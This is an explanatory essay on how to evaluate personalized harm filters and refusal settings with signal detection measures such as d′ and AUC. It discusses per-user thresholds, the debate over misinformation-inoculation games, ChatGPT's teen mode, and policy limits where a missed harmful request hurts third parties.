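The swap has to happen after training. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026), an audit of recommender systems, points out that if every user always has the same wrong profile during training, the model learns to treat it as that user's own. This could explain a result from Romanova and colleagues, in which models trained on similar users' histories reached 78.9% accuracy but fell to 76.1% when given the right histories. However, the models may just have learned what kinds of articles the similar users' histories contained. To keep the model from adapting to the wrong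 profiles, the audit freezes it after training, then swaps in the settings of users with similar levels of activity and averages over five random swaps.

Even a mismatched profile can have some effect. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), evaluators who knew nothing about a user preferred responses written without the user's profile 62.5% of the time, compared with 54.8% for evaluators who saw the profile. A scrambled profile removed 57% of this shift, which *UXBench Pro* rightly cites as evidence that the match between user and profile matters. But the remaining 43%, about 3 percentage points, occurred with a profile that didn't fit the user.

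The developer should also decide whether the filter is meant for new users. When Romanova and colleagues tested users who were in the training data, their own histories beat similar users' histories by 3.2 points. For users outside the training data, the advantage was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. A model can do better for the users it trains on by memorizing their habits, which doesn't help users who sign up later.

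If the personalized filter shows no gain, the test may be unable to detect one. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) uses a positive control to check for this. For each of 200 users, its models ranked one item the user had chosen against 99 others. A model that used written user profiles scored at most 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, while ranking items by popularity scored 0.70. A standard recommendation method scored 0.81 on the same data, so the data contained something to learn. The profile model had trained only on items its users had chosen, and could minimize its error with one offset per user and one per item. For a harm filter, simulated users like Ana and Ben, whose orderings the developer knows, could serve as a positive control.

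### Estimating d′ from a few dozen labels

Some filters give only decisions, so their developers have to estimate d′ from hits and false alarms. With few labels, a filter may well catch all of a user's harmful texts. H is then 1, z(H) is infinite and d′ has no usable value. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a text to each count:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (harmful texts + 1)

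F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (benign texts + 1)

If a filter flags all 25 harmful texts and 5 of 25 benign ones, the corrected rates are 0.98 and 0.21, and d′ is 2.87. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared this log-linear correction with one that changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1. The log-linear correction was usually less biased, and its bias always made d′ too low. The correction makes little difference when the rates are moderate. In Landy's example, with 47 hits and 21 false alarms on 60 items of each kind, it lowers d′ from 1.17 to 1.15.

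The correction should apply to every user and every system, including those with no extreme rates. Even then, the estimate of d′ is more biased when the threshold is very low or very high. Two filters that discriminate equally well can therefore have different estimates if one flags nearly everything.

Chance is a bigger problem than bias. The variance of d′ is approximately

H(1 − H) / [n_h φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n_b φ(z(F))²]

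where n_h and n_b are the numbers of harmful and benign texts, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Suppose a filter has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.2 on 25 texts of each kind. Its d′ is 1.68. Since z(0.8) is 0.84 and φ(0.84) is 0.28, each term equals 0.16 / (25 × 0.078), or 0.082. The variance is 0.163 and the standard error is 0.40.

The 95% interval for d′ runs from about 0.89 to 2.48, which corresponds to an AUC between 0.74 and 0.96. That range covers both a poor filter and an excellent one, so 50 labels are too few to tell whether a filter works well for a particular user. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 400 labels of each kind.

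The formula is an approximation. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, ran simulations with 20 to 80 trials of each kind and found that the formula can greatly overestimate the variance. They recommend calculating z for every possible number of hits and false alarms and weighting each value by its probability.

### Averaging over users

Averaging over many users can give an informative estimate of the gain in d′ even when the estimates for individual users are too noisy to be useful. If each filter's d′ has a standard error of 0.40 for a single user and the two filters' errors are independent, the difference in d′ for that user has a standard error of 0.57. If the true gain also varies between users with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average gain over 200 users has a standard error of only about 0.05. Testing both filters on the same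 texts usually reduces this error further, because a text that is hard for one filter tends to be hard for the other.

The users are the independent units, so a confidence interval should come from resampling users and keeping all of each user's labels together. Treating 10,000 labels from 200 people as 10,000 independent observations would make the interval too narrow.

A hierarchical model estimates the average and the individual users together. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) shows how to do this with ordinary regression software. For user u, the chance that the filter flags a text is

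P(flag) = Φ(d_u × y − c_u)

where y is ½ for a harmful text and −½ for a benign one. The slope d_u is the user's d′ and c_u is the criterion. The model assumes that both vary between users around a population average. To compare two filters, the developer can let d_u and c_u differ between them, and the average difference in d_u is then the gain in discrimination.

This approach moves each noisy estimate toward the average. Suppose true d′ values have a mean of 1.20 and a standard deviation of 0.40 across users. If one user's estimate is 1.68 with a standard error of 0.40, the model weights that estimate and the mean about equally, which gives 1.44. The method also needs no correction for rates of 0 or 1, because the other users' data keep the estimates finite.

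Without such a model, a developer may see differences between users that aren't there. The tutorial's data come from a memory experiment with 300 responses per person, in which the estimated standard deviation of d′ across people was 0.42. If users' true d′ values varied that much and each estimate had a standard error of 0.40, the raw estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.58.

When each user has only a few test items, chance can make personalization appear to matter much more to some users than to others. In one test by Romanova and colleagues, each user had about five items, and the 10% of users with the largest changes accounted for 51% of the total change. When the researchers randomly reassigned the results among users, the changes were almost as concentrated, with a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) of 0.758, compared with 0.761 in the real data. Any claim that a filter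 helps some users much more than others should be checked the same way.

### When harmful scores are more spread out

Averaging across users doesn't remove an error that has the same direction for all of them. One such error occurs when harmful and benign scores have unequal spread, because d′ then shifts with the threshold.

Suppose a user's benign texts have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful texts have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With the threshold at t, z(F) is −t and z(H) is (2 − t)/1.5, so

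d′ = (2 − t)/1.5 + t = 1.33 + t/3

This gives the following values at three thresholds.

| Threshold | H | F | d′ | d_a | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 1.57 | 0.87 |

Moving the threshold from 1 to 2 raises d′ from 1.67 to 2.00 even though the filter has learned nothing. This is a particular problem for personalized filters because many users ask for fewer false alarms, and a filter that only becomes more lenient for them would appear to discriminate better.

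To check for unequal spread, the developer can plot z(H) against z(F) at several thresholds. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the points lie on a straight line, called the z-ROC. Its slope is the standard deviation of the benign scores divided by that of the harmful ones. A slope of 1 means equal spread. In the example, the slope is 1/1.5, or 0.67.

If the slope is s, raising the threshold by one standard deviation of the benign scores adds 1 − s to d′. In Cacioli's study of factual questions, the slopes at a temperature of 1 ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. If harm scores have similar slopes, the same change of threshold would add between 0.16 and 0.46 to d′, which is as much as personalization could realistically add for many models.

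The measure d_a, in the table above, corrects for the slope:

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

d_a is the distance between the two means, divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. When s is 1, d_a equals d′. Cacioli's paper multiplies z(H), rather than z(F), by s, which is correct only if s is the inverse of the slope. One pair of H and F is not enough to find the slope, so calculating d_a requires data from several thresholds.

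AUC computed directly from the scores avoids the problem and is the better default. But a filter with unequal spread can have a higher AUC than another and still catch fewer harmful texts at the low false alarm rates users want, so the developer should also report the average hit rate at a fixed false alarm rate. With 25 benign labels, one false alarm is a 4% rate, so a 5% target requires more benign labels.

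### Getting a curve from a model that only answers or refuses

AUC and d_a need scores, and a chatbot that refuses some requests gives none. There are a few ways to get them.

If the model's token probabilities are available, the developer can ask it whether a text is harmful and use the log-odds of "yes" over "no" as the score. These scores can rank texts even when the model gives them all the same answer. Dong and colleagues note, about their questions on tools, that a permissive model may answer "yes" in two opposite situations but favor "yes" by a larger margin in the one where the tool would help. A general preference for the word "yes" adds about the same amount to every score, so it has little effect on AUC. However, a model's answer to a question about harm may not match what it refuses in practice.

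With repeated sampling, the developer measures refusals directly by sending each request many times and using the share of refusals as its score. If a model refuses one request 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, a single reply to each ranks them correctly with a probability of 0.60, counting ties as half. With 20 replies to each, the probability is about 0.90. Too few samples therefore make a filter's AUC look worse than it is, so every system in the comparison should get the same number of samples per request. Requests that the model always refuses remain tied with each other, as do requests that it always answers.

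The model can also rate each text, for example from 1 (surely benign) to 5 (surely harmful). Landy explains how a five-point scale yields four points on the ROC curve. The developer first counts only a 5 as a flag, then a 4 or 5, and so on. Hautus recommends ratings because they make rates of 0 and 1 less common. If the model uses only two or three of the five ratings, many texts will be tied and a finer scale may help.

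In laboratory experiments, researchers can also trace the curve by asking people to be more or less cautious. This works less well for language models. Cacioli found that a cautious system prompt hardly moved the criterion and lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25, so points collected under different prompts may not lie on the same curve.

Graded ratings from the users are useful too, because any two texts that a user rated differently can be compared, including two that the user would flag. The ordering can therefore be tested even for someone who flags everything. Yes-or-no labels don't allow this, because AUC then compares only harmful texts with benign ones.

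### Choosing texts that can reveal a difference

Two filters may look equally good because the test is too easy. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested their filter on two sets of harmful requests. It gave the blatant requests from AdvBench an average harm score of 0.98 and the unsafe requests from XSTest an average of 0.87. They then compared a single threshold with a more permissive arrangement that let the model answer borderline requests and checked some of its answers afterward. The permissive arrangement raised the number of requests answered from 2 to 3 out of 520 on AdvBench, and from 15 to 37 out of 200 on XSTest. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would have concluded that the two arrangements were equally safe.

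Easy texts also make gains in discrimination look smaller. Suppose 80% of the pairs used to compute a user's AUC are as easy to order as a death threat and a recipe, and every filter orders them correctly. If personalization raises the share of correct orderings among the other pairs from 60% to 75%, the overall AUC rises only from 0.92 to 0.95.

The test should include many texts that people disagree about. The developer can identify them from other people's ratings before running any filters. Choosing texts that the shared filter got wrong would bias the comparison against that filter, because almost any other filter would do better on them. Since contested texts are rarer in ordinary use than in this test, the developer should also report results for a random sample of the texts users receive.

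### How consistent the user is

Even a perfect model of a user's judgment can't predict a label that the user gave by accident. Suppose that half of a user's texts are harmful and that the user randomly gives a share e of all texts the wrong label. If a filter's AUC on the correct labels would be A, its expected AUC on the actual labels is

½ + (A − ½)(1 − 2e)

If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect filter has a measured AUC of 0.90. A true improvement from 0.80 to 0.90 appears as one from 0.74 to 0.82, so the label errors reduce the measured gain from 0.10 to 0.08.

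A developer can estimate the label error rate e by having users label some texts twice. If users give the same label both times for a share r of the texts, and their errors are independent, then 1 − 2e equals √(2r − 1). At the 86% to 91% consistency reported in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, a perfect filter would have an AUC of about 0.92 to 0.95. The actual limit is probably somewhat higher, because users mostly change their labels on borderline texts, which a good filter gives middling scores.

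The design of *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about manipulation and persuasion among teenagers, would suit this purpose. Each annotator labeled 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again without access to their earlier answers. The long batch in between makes those answers harder to remember. Thirty texts are too few to measure one person's consistency well (at 85% agreement, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points), so this estimate also has to be averaged over users.

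Removing inconsistent users changes which users the results apply to. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. It is safer to report results both with and without inconsistent users.

### Showing that discrimination did not change

Finding no significant difference in AUC doesn't prove that a change affected only the threshold, since a small or noisy test will usually find none. Suppose personalization raises the average AUC by 0.01, with a standard error of 0.02. The 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.05, so the result isn't significant, but the AUC could still have improved by 0.04. Similarly, the slopes of the models that Dong and colleagues trained on steered copies did not change significantly, but they may still have changed.

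An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. Before the test, the developer chooses a margin, such as 0.02 in either direction. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin, the developer can conclude at the 5% level that the filters are equivalent for practical purposes. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at 5%. With a difference of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.02, the interval is −0.023 to 0.043 and the test fails. With a standard error of 0.005, the interval is 0.002 to 0.018 and the test succeeds, even though the difference is also significantly above zero.

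Cacioli used this approach in the temperature experiment, setting the margins with simulations before collecting data. The widest margin was 0.016, and the actual changes in AUC were at least four times as large.

The margin should depend on what users would notice. For a filter with equal spreads that flags 5% of benign texts, raising AUC from 0.88 to 0.90 increases the hit rate from 51% to 57%. Someone who receives many abusive messages might well care about catching 6 more of every 100, so a margin of 0.02 may be too large.

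A margin of 0.01 takes much more data. With 25 harmful and 25 benign labels per user, an AUC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.05, by a standard approximation. If errors are independent and the gain is the same for everyone, the average difference over 200 users has a standard error of 0.005. The test would succeed only if the observed difference were 0.002 or less. With 1,000 users, it would succeed for differences up to about 0.006.

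## What each result allows a developer to claim

Since 2023, psychologists who study false news have argued over whether a popular kind of training improves people's discrimination or only moves their threshold. Like a filter, participants in these studies read news items and judge which are false. Researchers first reported that the training worked, but a reanalysis with ROC curves later raised the possibility that people had only become more suspicious.

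### Games that teach people to spot false news

In the browser game Bad News, the player spends about 15 minutes producing false news and gaining followers with six techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. Its designers compare it to a vaccine because a weak dose of manipulation is meant to prepare people to resist stronger ones. Go Viral! is a five-minute version about COVID-19.

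In most studies of the games, participants rated the reliability of news items from 1 to 7 before and after playing, and they rated false items lower afterward. Basol and colleagues concluded in 2020 that Bad News improves people's ability to spot misinformation techniques. But they analyzed only the ratings of the 18 false items, not those of the 3 true ones, so players who had become suspicious of everything would have given the same result.

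Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed five studies with the true items included. The ratings gave them an ROC curve and an AUC for each participant. To measure how readily people called items false, they used an index called B″D. If H is the share of false items that a person calls false, and F is the share of true items that the person calls false, then

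B″D = [HF − (1 − H)(1 − F)] / [HF + (1 − H)(1 − F)]

The index runs from −1, for someone who believes everything, to 1, for someone who believes nothing. The table gives averages before and after the game.

| Test | Participants | AUC | B″D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| Bad News, 2020 | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| Bad News, item set A | 480 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.36 |
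| Bad News, item set B | 480 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.17 |
| Bad News, long-term experiment 1 | 58 | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → 0.14 |
| Bad News, long-term experiment 2 | 54 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.05 → 0.20 |
| Go Viral!, study 1 | 1,771 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.03 → 0.13 |
| Go Viral!, study 2 | 151 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |

Suspicion rose in all eight tests, and the rise was significant in all but the one with item set B. AUC rose significantly in only three of them. In one of those three, the second study of Go Viral!, AUC also rose by 0.02 in the control group, which hadn't played the game.

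The 2019 study has a different problem, which is that its true items were too familiar to reveal general suspicion. They were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union. Players had heard both many times and rated them 6.1 out of 7 on average before the game. The false items were obscure inventions, such as a salary dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*. General suspicion would lower the ratings of items that people were unsure about, and all of those items were false. When the 2020 study included obscure true items, such as one about television ratings for the Super Bowl, players became more suspicious of both true and false items.

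A test of a harm filter can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two ambiguous harmful texts have scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and two obviously benign ones have scores of 0.1 and 0.3. The AUC is 0.75. If an instruction to be careful adds 0.2 to the score of every ambiguous text and doesn't change the others, the AUC rises to 1. If the benign texts were just as ambiguous, their scores would rise too and the AUC would stay at 0.75.

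### Two attempts to repeat the results

Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the 2020 study with four teams of psychology students, each of which prepared its own version. The 353 participants rated 24 false and 8 true tweets, played either Bad News or Tetris, and then rated the tweets again. Among those who played Bad News, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in the true ones by 0.51. AUC, which measures discrimination, did not change, and a Bayesian comparison favored no effect on discrimination over an effect by a factor of 8.43.

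The strongest evidence for the game had come from a 2023 study of 1,002 people at Indian universities, in which discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone rated two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after it, so the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and reversed the order for about half of them. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. The participants who saw the sets in the original order did not improve significantly either, so easier headlines may not fully explain the earlier result. With 150 people, the study could reliably detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations but could have missed a smaller one.

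Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the game may teach cues that also occur in true news. For example, reputable newspapers can be polarizing too. A player who learns such a cue would doubt both true and false news, much as a filter that relies on profanity will flag both abuse and delighted swearing.

They also list studies in which discrimination did improve. Among 516 Swedish school students, AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91. They dismiss this rise as negligible because the reported effect size is 0.06, but that figure looks too low. AUC typically has a standard deviation of about 0.2 in the other studies, so a rise of 0.04 would be an effect of about 0.2. However, the Swedish study had no control group.

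### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Proponents of the training replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall.

Stafford writes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that this result moved him back toward thinking the training works. His one reservation is that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to recognize, pooling more of them won't remove it.

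*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, another analysis, covering 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that this kind of training and media literacy lessons made people more likely to call information false but did not improve their discrimination. Financial incentives improved discrimination without moving the threshold. In *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025), one of three prebunking videos appeared to increase distrust of relevant content in general, while the other two did not.

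The dispute remains open in 2026, though the two sides may be closer on discrimination than their conclusions suggest. In the reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, AUC rose in seven of the eight tests and fell in none. Most of these gains were between 0.01 and 0.03, which a study pooling 37,000 people could detect but a study of 50 or 100 could not. The disagreement about suspicion is harder to explain, because suspicion rose in all eight tests. An independent experiment with a control group and many obscure true and false items would help settle both questions.

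If the training mainly makes people suspicious, it may do more harm than good. Suppose 5% of the news someone reads is false, and a game makes them reject 5 percentage points more of everything. Of every 1,000 items, they would reject 2.5 more false ones and 47.5 more true ones. Many people already err in this direction. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) summarizes 303 results from 67 papers, and in 203 of those results people made more errors on true news than on false news.

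### Four claims and the evidence they need

A developer who has only fitted a threshold to each user can claim that the filter "flags less", but not that it "understands what you find harmful". The table lists four more specific claims, the minimum evidence for each, and what that evidence does not rule out.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| "Fits your strictness" | A personal threshold reduces errors on held-out labels | The filter ranks texts the same way for everyone |
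| "Predicts your ratings" | Lower error on held-out ratings | The filter has learned only how high or low the user rates |
| "Tells harmful from benign better for you" | Higher per-user AUC than the shared filter with personal thresholds | The filter ranks texts better for everyone, with or without a profile |
| "Is aligned with your values" | A gain in per-user AUC that depends on the user's own profile and holds on new kinds of content | The filter knows little about the user's values beyond harm |

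A filter can also meet the third standard and fail the first two, since per-user AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how high the predicted ratings are overall. A developer therefore has to test each claim separately.

The fourth claim needs the most evidence, because a user's values should apply even to content they have never labeled. Suppose Ana flags profane jokes because they humiliate people. A filter that has learned her reason should rank a humiliating prank without swearing above harmless slapstick, but one that has learned only that she dislikes swear words has no basis for doing so. To tell these filters apart, a developer could leave one kind of content out of Ana's profile entirely and test the filter on that kind alone. A random split of her labels doesn't hold out a whole kind, because it puts some of every common kind in both parts.

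People's judgments of harm don't always follow from general principles, and a filter can't learn a principle that the user doesn't have, so this standard may seem too strict. But in that case the developer can still make the third claim, limited to the kinds of content in the test. For example, the developer could make the useful promise that the filter "ranks insults and profanity more as you do" without promising anything about religion or weapons.

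### Two published claims

Kumar and colleagues write in their abstract that toxicity classifiers "can improve in accuracy by 86% on average through personalized model tuning". The phrase "model tuning" suggests that the classifier learned something about each person, although only the thresholds changed. The 86% is also a relative figure, which makes the gain look larger than it is, since the same change cuts errors by only about half.

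A developer could more precisely claim that personal thresholds raised average accuracy from 37% to 68%. The test apparently used no held-out labels, so the result doesn't support even the claim "fits your strictness", though a test on new comments might well have supported it.

Li and colleagues write in the PluriHarms paper that personalization "significantly improves prediction of human harm judgments", a claim that matches their evidence much better. On held-out requests, GPT-4.1's error was lower with a rater's own examples (95% interval 0.185 to 0.207) than with averaged ones (0.242 to 0.266), and the intervals don't overlap. This is good evidence for a developer's claim that a filter "predicts your ratings".

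They argue that personalized methods "can directly learn a user's idiosyncratic weighting of harm-related features", which would change how the filter ranks requests. This explanation is plausible, but mean absolute error can't test it.

The result also does not support a claim about values. Li and colleagues split the 150 requests at random, so the test covers mostly the same kinds of harm as the examples. The 150 requests can include two variants of one original prompt, and if one is in the test set, the other has a 67% chance of being among the 100 rated examples. The researchers sorted harmful actions into 16 types, so they could run a harder test on the same data by leaving out one type at a time.

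### When a fitted threshold is enough

If users differ only in strictness, personal thresholds give them the full benefit of personalization. A developer who waited for per-user AUC to improve before offering personal thresholds would deny users that benefit.

A threshold also reveals less about the user than a learned profile does, since a detailed record of what offends someone could give away their religion, politics or sexuality.

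The wording matters even if the user is happier with the filter, because a looser setting also lets through more of what that user finds harmful. Raising Filter A's threshold, for example, tripled its misses. A user who chose a looser setting may accept this, but one who reads that the filter now "understands" them has no reason to expect more abuse, and may not think of moving the threshold back when they see it.

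Next to the slider, a developer could show estimates of how many more benign and harmful texts a looser setting will let through, and how many more benign texts a stricter setting will hide. These estimates would be based on texts the user has labeled or, where there are too few, on labels from similar users.

### ChatGPT's setting for teenagers

The most prominent adjustable safety setting of 2026 is based on age. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* announced a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 and automatically gives minors a version of ChatGPT with age-appropriate policies. OpenAI began using age prediction worldwide in January 2026 and described the protections as "designed to reduce exposure to sensitive content" (quoted in Republic World's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction to Flag Under‑18 ChatGPT Accounts*).

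A stricter version for teenagers followed in August, and OpenAI was trying to enroll all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). It tightens restrictions on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content, according to Elgan (2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*).

"Reduce exposure" is a suitably modest claim about strictness, since a version that refused more of everything would satisfy it. To show that the teen setting also discriminates well, OpenAI would have to report how often the setting refuses questions teenagers should be able to ask, such as how contraception works or how to help a friend with an eating disorder.

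In October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A filter can fail to block harmful content because its threshold is too high or because it does not distinguish requests for help from requests for dangerous instructions. Only a test that includes harmless requests can show which is the cause.

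Age prediction adds errors of its own. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the system identifies 90 of them but also misclassifies 5% of the adults as minors. The stricter version then has 135 users, a third of whom are adults, while 10 minors keep the adult version. Misclassified adults can correct the mistake by submitting a selfie to an identity verification service, but minors with the adult version have less reason to report the error.

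OpenAI has also planned a looser setting that would allow erotic content for adults. By September 2026 it had postponed this several times and had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI treated weapons differently. In late October it cut back the practical information that ChatGPT gives minors, but some of the new limits apply to users of all ages, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report for 2027. The report would be most useful if it gave the shares of harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused, separately for adults and minors.

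### When other people bear the cost of a miss

It makes sense to let adults set their own threshold for erotic content but not for help with weapons. A filter's mistakes mostly affect the reader when it controls only what that person reads. When it controls what a model will do for someone, a wrongful refusal affects the user, but a miss may harm other people.

In the second case, the user's own labels are the wrong standard. A stalker who asks for a woman's home address would label the request benign. A filter that learned his judgments perfectly would have a per-user AUC of 1 and help him find her. The labels have to come from a policy that takes the potential victims into account.

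Users can't be left to choose this threshold alone, because answering harmful requests hurts other people. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, a wrongful refusal does the user 1 unit of harm, and answering a harmful request does other people 100 units. For a filter with a d′ of 2.12, the threshold that minimizes total harm is close to the midpoint, where the filter refuses 86% of harmful requests and 14% of benign ones. The table compares this with a looser threshold that refuses only 1% of benign requests.

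| Threshold | Cost to users | Cost to others | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | 143 | 145 | 288 |
| Looser | 10 | 582 | 592 |

The looser threshold reduces users' losses by 133 units and increases everyone else's by 437. Users who considered only their own losses would turn the filter off entirely.

Information about the user can still help, because it can change how likely a request is to be harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 requests from verified toxicologists is harmful, the best criterion for them is higher by ln(10)/2.12, or about 1.09. The filter would then refuse fewer than 2% of their benign requests but miss about half of the harmful ones. This works only if the status is hard to fake. If typing "I am a toxicologist" were enough, people with harmful requests would type it too, and harmful requests would no longer be rare in that group.

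Filters on what people read can also affect others, as a streamer's settings do. If many readers use a filter that wrongly flags posts mentioning gay people, the people who wrote those posts lose much of their audience, and the readers may not notice. Someone who hides all threats might also miss one aimed at their family.

A developer can combine a fixed limit with a personal one by refusing a request if

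s_policy(x) > t_policy or s_user(x) > t_user

The first score measures harm to others, and its threshold is the same for everyone or depends only on facts that the developer has verified. The second score and threshold belong to the user, who can make the model stricter but can't remove the limit set by the first threshold. The user can't adjust that limit even when it blocks a harmless request. To prevent such refusals without letting through additional harmful requests, the developer has to build a filter that discriminates better.
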